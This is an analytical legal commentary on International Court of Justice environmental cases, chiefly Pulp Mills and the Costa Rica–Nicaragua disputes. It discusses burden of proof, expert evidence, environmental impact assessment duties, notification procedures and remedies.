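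CARU had also set discharge limits for only a few kinds of waste, such as oils and greases. For phosphorus and several other substances, the Court used Uruguay's own regulations and the mill's permit, so it judged Uruguay partly by standards that Uruguay had set. In January 2008 the mill's discharge of chlorinated compounds reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 6. The permit allowed yearly averages, and the Court found no breach "in the absence of convincing evidence" that the excess was more than an isolated episode, which left Argentina to prove that the problem had lasted.

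A limit on pollutants in the river is less useful to a claimant than a limit on a factory's discharge, because the excess pollution may have come from another source. CARU did have a standard for phenols, another group of pollutants, and the river sometimes exceeded it after the mill opened. But the river had also exceeded it long before then, and the Court found "insufficient evidence" to attribute any increase to the mill.

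### "Clear", "sufficient" or "conclusive"

The Court described the missing proof in several ways. It found no "clear evidence" on nonylphenols and dioxins, and it did not find "sufficient evidence" on harm to the river's animals and plants. In paragraph 265 it concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence or that the discharges had done harm.

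"Sufficient" leaves open how much evidence is enough, while "conclusive" leaves very little room for doubt. The Court probably did not intend a separate threshold for each pollutant, since it did not explain why a claim about dioxins should need stronger proof than a claim about damage to clams. Even so, a state deciding whether to sue over pollution could not tell from this judgment how much evidence it would need.

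*Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* argues that Argentina should have had to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely true than not. Greenwood, who voted with the majority, started from the Court's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, which required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". He reasoned that a less serious allegation needs less certainty, and that breaking environmental obligations on a shared river was serious but not comparable to genocide. He also thought the nature of environmental disputes would make it "all but impossible" for a state to prove its claim under a higher standard.

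That standard seems right, but Greenwood agreed with the Court that Argentina had not met even that. His conclusion is hard to dispute for dioxins but more debatable for nonylphenols, and he does not go through the pollutants one by one in his opinion.

The Court has since accepted part of the reasoning. In 2005 it had held Uganda responsible for unlawful military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2022 it decided what Uganda owed. According to the headnote of *Armed Activities* (2022), the standard of proof may vary from case to case and may depend on the gravity of the acts alleged, and it is higher for deciding whether a state broke the law than for deciding reparation. This supports Greenwood's starting point but does not settle the standard for pollution.

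### Judges without scientists

A standard of proof is of limited use to judges who cannot follow the evidence. Philippe Sands, who represented Argentina against Uruguay, describes this difficulty in *Water and international law* (2010). He had also worked on the earlier Danube case, in which the parties filed over 10,000 pages of argument, more than three-quarters of it scientific. A week of hearings gave the judges only about 13 hours of oral argument. Scientists often addressed the judges as advocates for one side, which saved time but meant that nobody tested their evidence by questioning them.

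Both parties did the same in *Pulp Mills*, and the Court objected. It said that people who give evidence based on their scientific knowledge should testify as experts or witnesses, so that the other party and the judges can question them. Greenwood called the practice unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the other side, and noted that some of these speakers had helped prepare the reports they were defending. The Court's objection has had some effect. In the 2013 hearings on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, scientists for both Australia and Japan testified as experts and were cross-examined.

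In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010) agreed that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and inform, but voted against the finding that it had not breached its substantive obligations. They argued that the Court had used a flawed method and so could not know whether the mill had polluted the river. They wrote that judges cannot tell without help whether a river needs a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model, or how phosphorus binds to sediment. The majority had nevertheless required Argentina to prove claims about such matters that the Court could not fully understand.

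The Court could have told the parties to present experts for questioning. The dissenters preferred that it use its power under Article 50 of its Statute to commission an expert opinion, on which both parties may then comment. The Court had used this power in the *Corfu Channel* case, when it asked three naval experts whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast, and in 1984, when it appointed an expert to help draw a maritime boundary between Canada and the United States. The dissenters also pointed to the World Trade Organization, whose panels usually appoint three to six experts, take their written answers and then question them at a meeting with the parties.

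They were equally critical of what they called *experts fantômes*, or phantom experts. Robert Jennings, a former President of the Court, had revealed that it quite often employed map-makers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the public or even the parties. The parties therefore had no chance to correct any mistakes these specialists made.

The case for appointing experts is strong, although it is hard to say how much difference they would have made. An expert could have assessed the competing models of the river or recommended tests for nonylphenols in the mill's waste water, but could not have established a trend from one fish. The dissenters' other argument would have helped Argentina more directly. They regarded respect for procedural obligations as "an essential indicator" of whether a state had met its substantive ones. They wrote that the two countries might have chosen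 a better site if Uruguay had followed the required steps.

In 2020, during the reparations phase of the dispute between the Congo and Uganda, the Court appointed its own experts. Sebutinde (2020), in *Armed Activities*, accepted that the Court could appoint experts but objected to their instructions. Citing the *Pulp Mills* ruling on the burden of proof, she argued that experts who fill gaps in one party's evidence relieve that party of part of its burden, which is unfair to the other. This is a real difficulty for the *Pulp Mills* dissenters. An expert who explains the evidence already before the judges leaves the burden of proof where it was, but sending one to collect new samples would in practice have helped Argentina, because missing evidence counted against it.

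Commentators differ on how much the experts contributed to the Court's 2022 reparations judgment. *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda* credits an expert's report with enabling the Court to link Uganda's actions to the damage to natural resources. *Now You See Them, Now You Don't* is more sceptical about the experts' role. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion, and the Court awarded $325 million, according to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*.

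### What a wetland was worth

The Court had already shown some flexibility about proof in 2018, when it awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland that both it and Costa Rica claimed. In 2015 the Court held that the land belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. It ordered Nicaragua to pay for the material damage, but the two states could not agree on a sum. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million, and Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504.

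The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) repeats the ordinary rule on the burden of proof, but adds that the Court may apply it flexibly, for example where the respondent is better placed to establish a fact. It also holds that a lack of adequate evidence about the extent of damage does not always rule out compensation. The Court drew this from the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. The tribunal in that case, quoting the US Supreme Court, had called it "a perversion of fundamental principles of justice to deny all relief" where the wrong itself makes the loss impossible to measure exactly. An approximate figure is enough if it is not a mere guess.

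Costa Rica claimed compensation for six kinds of loss: timber, other raw materials, the wetland's effect on air quality and carbon, its protection against natural hazards, soil and erosion control, and biodiversity. The Court rejected the hazards claim because Costa Rica had not shown that the wetland protected the area any less than before, and the soil claim because both channels had refilled with soil. It accepted that the other four losses had occurred, because Nicaragua had removed nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation.

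The amount was much less certain. Costa Rica assumed that everything would take 50 years to recover, but the Court found no clear evidence of the wetland's full condition before the digging. Nicaragua based its figure on what Costa Rica pays landowners to protect habitat, which the Court thought a poor measure of what an internationally protected wetland provides. The Court rejected both valuations and looked at the ecosystem as a whole. It started from an alternative Nicaraguan calculation of $84,296, explained why this was too low, and raised it to $120,000 without showing how it arrived at the increase.

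| Part of the award | Amount (US$) |
|---|---:|
| Lost environmental goods and services | 120,000.00 |
| Restoring the wetland | 2,708.39 |
| Costa Rica's costs and expenses | 236,032.16 |
| Interest on those costs | 20,150.04 |
| **Total** | **378,890.59** |

Nicaragua paid the full amount in March 2018, according to ESCR-Net's *Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*.

The Court was far stricter about Costa Rica's expenses, which receipts could prove. It refused to reimburse one helicopter trip because the flight record showed that the aircraft had not flown near the site. For the environmental damage, the Court held the missing baseline against Costa Rica's valuation but did not reject the claim because of it. It accepted less proof of how much the wetland had lost, but still required Costa Rica to show that damage existed and that Nicaragua's unlawful acts had caused it.

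Argentina would have gained little from this approach in 2010, because it would still have had to link Uruguay's breach to some actual harm. The breach was a failure to inform and consult, which does not itself add phosphorus to a river. Nicaragua's unlawful activities included the digging itself, so the cause of the tree loss was clear.

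## What did Pulp Mills require a state to do before building?

Argentina failed to prove that the Orion mill had polluted the river, but it won its complaint that Uruguay had authorized the mills before giving Argentina the information it was owed. The judges could decide that complaint from dates and documents.

### From prevention to assessment

In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice based the duty to assess a project on the older duty of prevention. In paragraph 101 the Court traced the duty of prevention to *Corfu Channel*, where it had held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to "be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

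The word "knowingly" leaves a gap, because a government that never studies a project can say that it did not know. The Court largely closed this gap in paragraph 204. The 1975 Statute does not mention an EIA, but Article 41 obliges both states to protect the river and prevent its pollution. The Court interpreted that obligation in light of later practice, since the meaning of some treaty terms can evolve. It held that assessment had "gained so much acceptance among States" that general international law now required it for industrial projects that risk significant cross-border harm, particularly to a shared resource. It also held that a state that skipped the assessment would not have exercised due diligence.

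The duty therefore binds even states that have never signed a treaty about assessment. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, considers this by far the most significant part of the judgment. In 2015 the Court extended the duty beyond industrial activities. McIntyre also welcomes the Court's decision to base the duty on prevention. Some lawyers had based it on non-discrimination, under which a state that studies a project's effects on its own citizens must also study the effects on its neighbour's. Under that rule, a state that did not study the effects at home might not have to study them abroad.

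The Court gave little evidence for such an important rule. It cited no survey of what states do in practice. Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill, so the two governments disagreed only about what the assessment had to contain.

### What the assessment must contain

Uruguay argued that an EIA is a national procedure and that international law sets no conditions on its content, except that it must cover potential harm to people, property and the environment in other states. Uruguay saw no need to assess remote or speculative risks. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that lists what an EIA must include, and on guidelines that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted in 1987.

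The Court mostly agreed with Uruguay. Neither state had joined the Espoo Convention. Both had to take the UNEP guidelines into account, but the guidelines were not binding and called only for detail in proportion to the likely environmental effects. Each state may therefore decide, in its legislation or when it authorizes a project, what the assessment must contain. It must consider the project's size, nature and likely impact, and carry out the assessment with due diligence before the project begins. Once the project is operating, the state must monitor its effects, if necessary for as long as the project lasts.

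McIntyre fears that without any minimum content, the new duty could lose "much of its useful effect". He thinks the Court could have used the Espoo Convention as a benchmark even though it did not bind these two states, and he notes that it specifically covers large pulp mills. The criticism is persuasive. The requirement of due diligence should allow a court to reject a sham study, but the judges did not say what would make a study inadequate, and they did not closely examine the two faults that Argentina alleged.

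Argentina's first complaint was that the EIA had not considered other sites for the mill. The UNEP guidelines call for a description of practical alternatives "as appropriate". According to a study for the mill's lender, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), Botnia had evaluated four sites in 2003 and rejected all but Fray Bentos. La Paloma had little fresh water and was an important habitat for birds. Nueva Palmira was too close to homes and to places of recreational and cultural value. At Paso de los Toros, the river ran too low in the dry season, other users might need the water, and the infrastructure was poor.

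The Court was "not convinced" by Argentina's argument that nobody had assessed possible sites. Argentina thus had to prove an omission, and Uruguay could answer with fairly weak evidence. The IFC study, dated September 2006, came nineteen months after Uruguay issued Orion's initial permit and described a comparison made by Botnia, the company that wanted to build. The Court also mentioned Uruguay's repeated assurances that it had assessed the site thoroughly. The Court did not ask how Botnia had weighed the main objection to Fray Bentos, that the current there sometimes reverses.

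Argentina's other complaint was that Uruguay had not properly consulted the people who lived along the river. Both governments agreed that consultation should form part of an EIA, but the Court held that no legal obligation to consult arose "from the instruments invoked by Argentina". It also found that Uruguay had consulted them. Argentine organizations had taken part in meetings in December 2003 and May 2004. A public hearing at Fray Bentos in December 2004 drew people from both countries, who submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. A mediation group working for the IFC conducted more than 80 interviews in 2005, but by then Uruguay had issued the initial permit.

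Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, concludes that the duty to assess does not include public consultation. She finds the legal ruling somewhat surprising because modern treaties emphasize consultation so much. The Court's wording supports a narrower conclusion. It ruled only on the texts Argentina had cited, and because it found that Uruguay had consulted people, it did not need to decide whether customary law required consultation.

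### Notice and negotiation

The 1975 Statute is much more specific about procedure. Under Articles 7 to 12, a state planning works liable to affect the river must first inform the river commission, CARU. CARU then has 30 days to make a preliminary assessment of whether the plan might cause the other state significant damage. If CARU thinks it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify the other state through CARU, so it cannot use its own vote on CARU to prevent notification.

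The notice must include enough technical data for the neighbour to judge the probable impact. The neighbour has 180 days from receiving the full documentation to respond, and CARU may extend this period if the plan is complex. If the neighbour does not object in time, the work may go ahead. An objection must specify which parts of the plan could do significant harm, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two states then have another 180 days to reach agreement, after which either may go to the Court. Without an extension, the time limits add up to 390 days.

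Uruguay failed at the first step, informing CARU, for both mills. It argued that it could not usefully inform CARU until it had all the technical data, which might come after it issued the initial environmental permit. The Court held that CARU needed only a plan developed enough for a preliminary assessment, and that Uruguay had to supply this before issuing the permit. Uruguay had sent CARU a public summary of the assessment for ENCE's mill and nothing about Orion. The companies had briefed CARU, but this did not count because the duty to inform falls on the state.

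Argentina also received its notice too late. Uruguay sent it the EIA for ENCE's mill 18 days after issuing that mill's permit, and the file for the Orion mill between six and eleven months after permitting it. The Court held that the neighbour must receive the EIA before the planning state decides whether the project is environmentally viable, so that the neighbour can help ensure the EIA is complete. Uruguay argued that its own law allowed it to issue the permits first, but a state cannot rely on its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

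Early notice partly makes up for the lack of rules on an assessment's content. A neighbour that receives an inadequate study in time can say what is missing. Under the Statute, the 180 days do not start until the documentation is complete, so the planning state has a reason to do the study properly. A neighbour that can rely only on the general duty to assess has no such timetable.

Finally, Uruguay argued that the two governments had agreed to bypass the procedure, first through an understanding between their foreign ministers in March 2004 and then by setting up the high-level group in 2005. The Court accepted that they could have agreed to this for a particular project. But Uruguay never sent the information it had promised in 2004, and Argentina did not give up its rights by joining the later talks.

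Those talks did count as the negotiation the Statute requires. The Court held that Uruguay could neither build nor authorize building while they continued, because otherwise the talks would have no purpose. Uruguay accepted that a state must not carry out its project during negotiations, but regarded the groundwork and foundations as only preparatory. The Court considered them part of the construction.

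The prohibition ended on 3 February 2006, by which time both governments had declared that the talks had failed. Argentina argued that Uruguay remained in breach for as long as it continued with the mill. The Court disagreed and held that Uruguay could from then on build "at its own risk", although Botnia was building under permits that Uruguay had issued too early. A state that authorizes a project prematurely and then negotiates without success therefore ends up with the same rights as a state that waited, but with construction further along. In the Court's defence, a duty to negotiate is not a duty to agree, so Argentina could not have blocked the mill even if Uruguay had followed every step. But Argentina did lose a chance to influence the project before Uruguay was committed to it.

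### The attempt to halt construction

Argentina had tried to protect that chance by asking for provisional measures when it sued in May 2006. These are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court gives judgment. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006) records that Argentina wanted Uruguay to suspend the permits and stop work on Orion. Argentina called the site "the worst imaginable" for protecting the river, and warned that further construction would create a "fait accompli" and deprive it of an objective assessment of whether the mills should be built at all, or built elsewhere.

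In July the International Court of Justice refused, by fourteen votes to one, to order a halt to construction. Payne explains that the judges were not convinced that Uruguay's procedural breaches or the continuing construction would cause harm that they could not reverse later. Uruguay would bear the risk of having built if Argentina eventually won, and it had told the Court it accepted that it might have to dismantle the mills.

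Payne doubts that a court can rely on this. Once a state has built a major project, she writes, it may not seem realistic to expect the state to dismantle it. The two mills together were a $1.7 billion investment, the largest in Uruguay's history. She also suggests, more hopefully, that scrutiny by the Court and the IFC might improve a project until it becomes acceptable.

### The votes and the remedy

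In 2010 the Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations and that declaring the breach was appropriate satisfaction. Only Santiago Torres Bernárdez, Uruguay's choice as judge ad hoc, voted against. The Court also found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations, with Al-Khasawneh, Simma and Vinuesa dissenting. The procedural finding covered both the Orion mill and ENCE's mill, which was never built.

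Besides a declaration, Argentina asked the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the Orion mill, pay compensation for losses in tourism, farming and other sectors, and guarantee that it would follow the consultation procedure in future. All the judges voted against these orders, including the three who thought that Uruguay had breached its substantive obligations.

Dismantling the mill would have been a form of restitution, which restores the situation that existed before the wrongful act. A state can claim restitution unless it is materially impossible or its burden is out of all proportion to its benefit. The two sides disagreed about whether the burden would be disproportionate, but the Court did not decide the point. It reasoned that a remedy must suit the breach, and that dismantling the mill did not suit a procedural breach, because Uruguay had been free to build after February 2006 and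 had breached no substantive obligation. The Court refused compensation for the same reasons. It also saw no need for a guarantee of future compliance, because it presumes that states will act in good faith. The remaining remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, which Uruguay had said in its written pleadings would be adequate satisfaction for any such breach.

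This follows from the separation of procedural and substantive obligations, but it fits badly with the Court's refusal in 2006 to halt construction. The Court was reassured at the time that Uruguay was building at its own risk. The 2010 judgment showed that Uruguay's procedural breaches had never put the mill at much risk, and that Argentina also needed to prove a substantive breach.

### Is procedure cheap to breach?

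Argentina objected that a declaration was not enough, because a procedural breach can keep causing harm after it ends. The objection is strong, because a government that expects its neighbour to have trouble proving harm can skip the notice, save several months and risk only an embarrassing judgment some years later. The Court did not discuss whether Argentina deserved a remedy for losing the chance to influence the choice of site.

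Uruguay did face pressure outside the Court. Payne reports that one lender pulled out after an Argentine organization complained about flaws in the projects, and that public pressure drove ENCE away. She credits campaigners and the IFC's lending rules with improving Orion's environmental controls. But this pressure worked because the mills needed foreign companies and lenders that cared about their reputations. A state that built a factory with its own money would face much less such pressure.

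McIntyre's reading of the judgment suggests that a procedural breach is more serious for a state when harm occurs, though he does not discuss whether the remedy was too weak. He argues that the duty of prevention is too general to apply until duties to notify, consult and exchange information specify what it requires in practice. If harm occurs, a state's failure to follow these procedures is key evidence that it did not exercise due diligence, while following them helps to show that it did. On this view, if Argentina had proved that the mill was poisoning fish, Uruguay's late notices would have counted heavily against it.

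McIntyre is probably right, since the Court treated a missing EIA as a failure of due diligence. But his argument mainly helps a claimant that can prove harm, and Argentina could not. It is also stronger when a state has made no assessment than when it has shared one late. Uruguay had assessed Orion before authorizing it, and the Court did not treat the delay in sending the assessment to Argentina as a lack of diligence. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a state that makes no assessment, but causes no proven harm, breaches the duty of prevention or only a procedural duty.

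## Why did Costa Rica lose on assessment but win on harm?

In the ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), five years after *Pulp Mills*, the judges held unanimously that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside Nicaragua's San Juan River without first carrying out an EIA. But the Court also held that Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. It also rejected Costa Rica's complaint that Nicaragua had dredged the river without a proper assessment of its own.

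### The dredging and the road

The San Juan flows from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. On the way it divides into the large Colorado River, which lies in Costa Rica, and the much smaller Lower San Juan. Under an 1858 treaty, Nicaragua owns the San Juan, while Costa Rica owns much of the right bank and may navigate the river. Each country has a nearby wetland protected by the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty.

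On 18 October 2010 Nicaragua began to dredge the San Juan River to make it easier to navigate. It also dug one of the channels that led to the 2018 compensation award, and sent soldiers to the disputed land. Costa Rica sued a month later. In December 2010 Costa Rica started building a road, Route 1856, and a year later Nicaragua sued over it. The Court joined the two cases in 2013.

The dispute over the channel and the soldiers was about sovereignty, while the environmental claims concerned the road and the dredging of the river itself. Each state accused the other of failing to assess a project and of causing harm with it, so the judges had to apply the same rules to both.

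### When a state must assess

In *Pulp Mills* the Court had not said how a state should find out whether its project needs an EIA. In paragraphs 104 and 153 of the 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice set out a sequence. Before a state begins an activity that could damage another state's environment, it must:

1. ascertain whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm;
2. carry out an EIA if there is such a risk;
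3. notify the other state and consult it in good faith if the EIA confirms the risk, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce it.

These duties rest on the state pursuing the activity. It "fell on Costa Rica, not on Nicaragua" to assess the road's risks objectively, taking account of all the relevant circumstances. This rule determines who must investigate before building, whereas the reversed burden of proof that Argentina had wanted would determine who loses if the judges later cannot tell whether the project did harm.

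Costa Rica's counsel told the Court at the hearings that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build, and had concluded that the road posed no risk of significant harm. Counsel said that the works were modest, that the road was not a highway and partly followed existing tracks, and that the only possible risk was of some sediment washing into a river that already carried a great deal of it. The Court replied in paragraph 154 that Costa Rica had produced no evidence that it had made this assessment.

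Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, takes this to mean that the state undertaking an activity must prove that it made an assessment. That seems right, and it is consistent with the ordinary burden of proof. Costa Rica asserted that the assessment existed, so it had to prove it, and any record would have been in its own files. Even a short dated memorandum would have answered the Court's objection, although the judges might still have disagreed with its conclusion.

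The Court described a preliminary assessment as "one of the ways" in which a state can check for risk, and did not treat the lack of one as the breach. It judged for itself whether the road had posed a risk at the end of 2010.

The Court found that the project was substantial. The road is nearly 160 kilometres long and follows the river for 108.2 kilometres. About half of that riverside stretch was completely new. About half of the stretch lies within 100 metres of the bank, nearly 18 kilometres within 50 metres, and some parts within 5 metres. Much of the road would run across slopes, and almost a quarter of it through land that had been forest, so rain could easily wash soil into the river. Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse. The road would also cross Costa Rica's protected wetland and pass close to Nicaragua's. The Court concluded that the road posed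 a risk of significant transboundary harm, and that Costa Rica therefore had to carry out an EIA.

One strength of the Court's reasoning is that Costa Rica could have learned nearly all of this from a map before work began. But the reasoning gives other governments little idea of how much risk makes an EIA compulsory. Bhandari (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, agrees that Costa Rica owed an EIA but regrets that international law offers "almost no guidance" on when a state needs one or what it must contain. He quotes the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, which defines the relevant risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the size of its impact. The Court estimated neither for the road. A government planning 20 kilometres of road half a kilometre from a border river would know from this judgment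 which factors to consider, but not whether it had to commission an EIA.

The Court's method also gives the duty to check for risk little force of its own. If a state starts building without checking, and the Court later decides that there was no risk, the state had no duty to carry out an EIA. The Court did not say that failing to check would itself be a breach.

### The emergency and the late studies

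Costa Rica also argued that an emergency had excused it from doing an EIA. Nicaraguan troops had occupied land that Costa Rica regarded as its own, and the road would give access to police posts and remote communities along the river and help people leave if fighting broke out. Costa Rica claimed that its domestic law could exempt it in such an emergency because *Pulp Mills* had left the content of an assessment to each state. Alternatively, it claimed that international law itself contained an emergency exemption.

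The Court rejected the argument from domestic law outright. A state may decide what goes into an EIA, but not whether international law requires one. Otherwise a government could escape the duty by passing a statute.

The Court rejected Costa Rica's emergency argument on the facts. The road would take several years to build. The dispute over the occupied land was already before the Court, which soon ordered provisional measures. The road reached only part of the area Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate, and Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crossed. Costa Rica also declared the emergency on 21 February 2011, after work had begun. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a real emergency could excuse a state from an EIA or let it postpone one. A government that had to raise a flood barrier within a week would still have an arguable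 case, but it would need to show that the danger was imminent and that the works responded to it.

Costa Rica's remaining defence was that it had carried out environmental studies: an environmental management plan in April 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up study in January 2015. The Court refused to count these as an EIA because they described damage that the finished stretches had already done and suggested ways to reduce it, but did not evaluate the risk of future harm. The diagnostic assessment also came about three years into construction. An EIA has to come before construction because its purpose is to influence how a state designs and builds the project, and by November 2013 it was too late for a study to move the finished stretches further from the bank.

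Costa Rica's studies may have helped it meet its separate duty to monitor the road, but monitoring does not replace the earlier assessment. Costa Rica must also carry out an EIA for any further works on the road or beside the river that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, and it accepted this.

The Court's treatment of notification is less satisfactory. Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had neither notified nor consulted it. The Court declined to examine the complaint under general international law, because Costa Rica had not carried out an EIA. On the Court's approach, the duty to notify arises when an EIA confirms the risk, so a state that skips the EIA never incurs the duty. Costa Rica therefore breached the duty to assess, while a state that had done an EIA and kept it to itself might have breached the duty to notify instead. The Court had itself just found that the road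 was risky, so it could have held that Costa Rica should at least have told Nicaragua.

Nicaragua's treaty arguments on procedure also failed. For example, the Court read the Convention on Biological Diversity as requiring states to introduce procedures for EIAs, but not to carry out an EIA for a particular road.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) argues that notifying a neighbour only after the EIA is finished may be too late, because the neighbour may hold information that the assessment needs. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan or allow Costa Rica to take them, so it is hard to see how Costa Rica could have assessed the effect on the river without asking Nicaragua for help. The Espoo Convention requires notice before the EIA for a similar reason. Donoghue did not read the judgment as ruling out earlier notice where due diligence calls for it. That is the better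 reading, though the Court's words do not make it obvious.

### Did the Court judge Nicaragua by the same test?

The Court dealt with Costa Rica's complaint about the dredging much more quickly. It explains in paragraph 105 that Nicaragua had studied in 2006 how the dredging would affect its own environment. The study also stated that the work would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River, and experts for both sides later agreed. After considering the expert evidence, the Court found that the programme planned in 2006 had posed no risk of significant harm to the Colorado or to Costa Rica's wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not need to carry out an environmental impact assessment, or to notify or consult Costa Rica.

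Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen as judge ad hoc, joined the finding against Costa Rica on the road but dissented on the dredging. He accused the Court of a "backward looking approach" to the dredging because he thought it had let later evidence decide whether there had been a risk at the start. In the road case, the Court had instead asked what Costa Rica could have foreseen in 2010, and had disregarded Nicaragua's later failure to prove harm.

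Dugard supports this with a close reading of the evidence on the wetland. Nicaragua's planning documents examined the effects on its own wetland but not on Costa Rica's. In 2011 a Ramsar mission reported that changes to the river from dredging would alter the wetlands of both countries, and that it was important to study the effects before going ahead. Nicaragua dismissed the report as a draft that the Ramsar secretariat had never finished. One of Nicaragua's experts, Professor van Rhee, had not seen the report when Costa Rica's lawyers cross-examined him about it. Nicaragua had also called William Sheate, a specialist in EIAs, to testify against the road. Sheate said that a site's protection under the Ramsar Convention should be enough to require an EIA, which would have applied equally to Nicaragua's dredging.

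Experts for both sides also said that Nicaragua had scaled down the dredging after 2006, and evidence that the smaller programme was harmless does not show that the original plan would have been. Costa Rica's main expert, Colin Thorne, at first called the risks serious. He later accepted that the smaller programme would probably do less damage to the wetlands, but warned of adverse effects if Nicaragua expanded it to meet its original goal. In its press release, the International Court of Justice gives a reason that does not appear in paragraph 105, that the dredging was "of a limited scope". This description fits the reduced programme better than the original one.

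A court may rely on later evidence to judge an earlier risk. For example, an expert in 2015 can calculate what a plan from 2006 would have done. It would be hindsight, however, to conclude from the absence of harm that there had never been a risk. The Court's conclusion about the Colorado River was fairly well supported because the experts agreed, although Dugard thought their agreement in 2015 did not settle what risk the 2006 plan had posed.

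Dugard's criticism is persuasive for the wetland, though less so for the Colorado. The Court's best defence on the wetland is that Costa Rica mainly feared a loss of water from the Colorado, which could in turn have damaged the wetland. If the dredging would not reduce the flow, it would not harm the wetland in that way. But Thorne's report had also described other dangers, including cloudier water and damage to plants and animals in the river, and the Court did not discuss them when it decided that there had been no risk.

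The Court found no proof that the road had caused harm, so under the same approach it could have concluded that there had been no risk in 2010 and therefore no duty to carry out an EIA. It was right not to reason this way, because governments would have little reason to investigate beforehand if the duty disappeared whenever a project turned out well.

The one real difference between the two states was that Nicaragua could produce a 2006 document, written four years before the dredging began, that reached a conclusion about the flow of the Colorado, a river in Costa Rica, while Costa Rica could produce nothing that predated its road. The Court did not say that the 2006 study served as a preliminary assessment, though it might have done so, at least for the Colorado. It did note Nicaragua's promise to carry out a new study, this time covering transboundary harm, before any substantial expansion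 of the dredging.

Dugard blamed the hindsight partly on the legal basis of the duty. If the duty to carry out an EIA is only an aspect of due diligence, he argued, a state can say afterwards that no diligence was due because no harm occurred. He wanted the Court to treat the EIA as an independent obligation that arises when there is a risk, whatever happens later. Donoghue, by contrast, was not confident that states' practice supported a separate customary rule on EIAs, and preferred to judge every case by due diligence. But she also held that a state which is careless at the planning stage is in breach even if no damage follows. Her approach therefore need not lead to the result Dugard feared, as long as judges ask what the state should have known when it made its plans. The trouble with paragraph 105 is the evidence the Court relied on, and an independent duty would not have prevented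 the Court from relying on it.

### How much sediment came from the road?

Nicaragua still had to prove that the road had harmed the river. It argued that Costa Rica had cleared trees, left piles of earth in the rain and built without proper drainage, and that this had washed large quantities of soil into the San Juan. Both sides agreed that sediment from the road was reaching the river but disagreed about how much.

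Neither side had full access to the evidence. Nicaragua's experts could not measure the eroding slopes because the road lay in Costa Rica, and Costa Rica could not sample the river without Nicaragua's permission. Both sides therefore relied heavily on estimates. According to the International Court of Justice, Nicaragua estimated that the road added 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment a year, including soil from the access roads. Costa Rica put the figure at 75,000 tonnes, and thought even this was too high because it ignored recent repairs. An expert for Nicaragua estimated that the river carried about 13.7 million tonnes a year in total. Costa Rica estimated 12.678 million, based on measurements in the Colorado River.

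The road's share of the river's sediment depends on which estimates one combines:

| Estimate of sediment from the road (tonnes a year) | Share if the river carries 12.678 million tonnes | Share if the river carries 13.7 million tonnes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 75,000 (Costa Rica) | 0.59% | 0.55% |
| 190,000 (Nicaragua, low) | 1.50% | 1.39% |
| 250,000 (Nicaragua, high) | 1.97% | 1.82% |

The Court saw no need to decide whose experts were right. Even Nicaragua's highest estimate of the sediment from the road was slightly less than 2 per cent of the lower estimate of the river's sediment load. Costa Rica had made a similar calculation from the figures of Nicaragua's experts, and Nicaragua did not contest it. The Court therefore accepted that the road contributed "at most 2 per cent" of the river's sediment. It held that it could not infer significant harm from this, particularly since the natural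 load varied so much.

This was a sensible way to avoid a dispute between experts. But a yearly average can hide a short, damaging episode, as with the phosphorus from the Orion mill. Nicaragua argued that a hurricane or tropical storm would multiply the sediment from the road at least tenfold. Costa Rica called this exaggerated, and the Court did not resolve the point. A storm would presumably also wash more soil into the river from elsewhere, so the road's share need not rise in proportion.

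Nicaragua tried to avoid the comparison with the river's total load by arguing that any measurable detrimental effect was significant. It relied on the International Law Commission's commentary on the prevention of transboundary harm. The passage that Bhandari quotes from this commentary says that harmful effects must be measurable, but also that significant harm is "something more than 'detectable'". Nicaragua had treated a necessary condition as sufficient, and the Court rightly rejected the argument. The Court also rejected the claim that the river was already so full of sediment that any addition must do harm, because Nicaragua had not shown that the river had reached that limit.

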